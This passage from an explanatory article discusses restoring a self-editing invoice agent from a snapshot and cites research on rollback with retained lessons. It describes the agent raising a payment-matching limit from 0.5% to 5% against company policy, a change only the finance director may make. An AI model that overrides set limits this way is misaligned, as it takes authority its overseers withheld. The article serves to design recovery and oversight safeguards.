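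Restoring the server must not erase its list of used codes. Zheng and colleagues cite a report from a user of Vault, a program that stores passwords and access codes, in which a single-use code reappeared after someone restored the server from a snapshot. A restore can also bring back old permissions. If the company withdrew the agent's right to edit skills on 12 March, restoring settings saved before then could give that right back. Ding and colleagues propose an evaluation scheme that attaches a counter to permissions and raises it with every change, so a service can check an action against the permissions in force when the agent acts.

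Most of this requires some extra code for each tool. *Atomix* reports a modest amount, about 17 lines per tool, but leaves running the system across several machines to future work.

### Learning the same mistake again

Even if all of this works and the restored agent pays nobody twice, it will be in the same state as on 28 February. The agent decided to raise the limit the day after that, so it could make the same decision again.

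The restore removes the edit and every trace of why it was wrong, including the correction of 12 March. It is therefore riskier than an ordinary rollback, which keeps version 8 where the agent or an employee can find it. If the version history is inside the recovery boundary, the restored history ends at version 7.

The evidence that prompted the edit may still be there after a restore, as it may after an ordinary rollback. If the agent raised the limit because three suppliers had complained about queries over a few euros, their emails will still be in the mailbox, and the restored 0.5% limit will soon provoke new complaints. The agent won't necessarily raise the limit again, as the repeated runs showed, but the company would be relying on luck to prevent it.

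The best evidence on this comes from much shorter tasks. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint when it gets stuck. Before each return, a model writes down lessons from the abandoned attempt. These lessons stay outside the checkpoint, and the restored agent reads them. The researchers compared several versions on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, using the older model DeepSeek-V3.

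| What the agent could do | Tasks solved | Restores per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither restore nor keep lessons | 67.89% | – |
| Keep lessons without restoring | 70.48% | – |
| Restore without keeping lessons | 69.37% | 1.30 |
| Restore and keep lessons | 76.75% | 0.92 |

Restoring an earlier state without keeping lessons gained only 1.5 percentage points over an ordinary agent. The agent also went back more often without the lessons, as we'd expect if it kept making the same mistakes. But on GAIA, a set of general questions that require tools, an agent using the newer model Qwen3.8-27B did about two points better when it kept lessons without restoring anything than when it did both.

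One failed run resembles the company's problem. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop in a simulated bathroom. It first picked up a hand towel, and because it could hold only one thing, every later attempt to pick something up failed with the message "Nothing happens." The fourth restore finally returned it to the start with an empty hand, and it immediately picked up the towel again.

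The lessons the agent kept in this run were wrong. According to several of them, the cloth could not be picked up, but the real obstacle was the towel. Because of these lessons, the agent avoided the right object and used up its 100 steps after nine restores. An agent can therefore repeat a fault after an accurate restore if its explanation of the fault is wrong.

These tasks take a few dozen steps, and the environment resets completely. None involves an agent that rewrites its own skills over days, so the company can't use the results to estimate how likely a second edit is. But the results make it doubtful that restoring is enough by itself, and they show that the explanation should be prepared as carefully as the checkpoint.

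### What has to stay outside the boundary

Other recent designs also carry experience across a restore. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, then adds notes from all earlier rewinds to the context. It reads the model's outputs and tool results from before the checkpoint from a log, so those steps don't run again. Yu and colleagues object that it doesn't explicitly check whether the notes still hold in the restored state. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) trains an agent to abandon an unproductive attempt before it fails completely and, before going back, to distil what it learned.

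Their own memory keeps the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of earlier attempts, and the reason the last one failed. They deliberately leave out the agent's current situation, because a statement such as "the invoice is in the queue" may have been true only before the restore. They treat observations that resulted from undone actions as history, to be checked again before use.

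For the invoice agent, a similar record might look like this.

| Kept outside the boundary | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the restore | "The 5% limit broke company policy, which allows 0.5%. Only the finance director can change this." | The agent raises the limit again |
| Evidence already considered | The three complaints, with the finance director's reply | The agent treats old complaints as news |
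| External effects since the checkpoint | Payments, emails and used approvals, with their references | The agent pays or writes twice |
| Facts that have changed | Halden's new postal address | The agent writes to the old one |

An employee should write or at least check the reason, since an agent's own diagnosis may be as wrong as the one about the cloth. The agent should be able to read the record but not edit it. The harness should load the reason at the start of every session, so that the agent doesn't need a memory search to find it.

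The record's wording also matters. If it contained only "never change the matching skill", the agent would keep the 0.5% limit but would never add the `price_difference` field that the payment skill needs.
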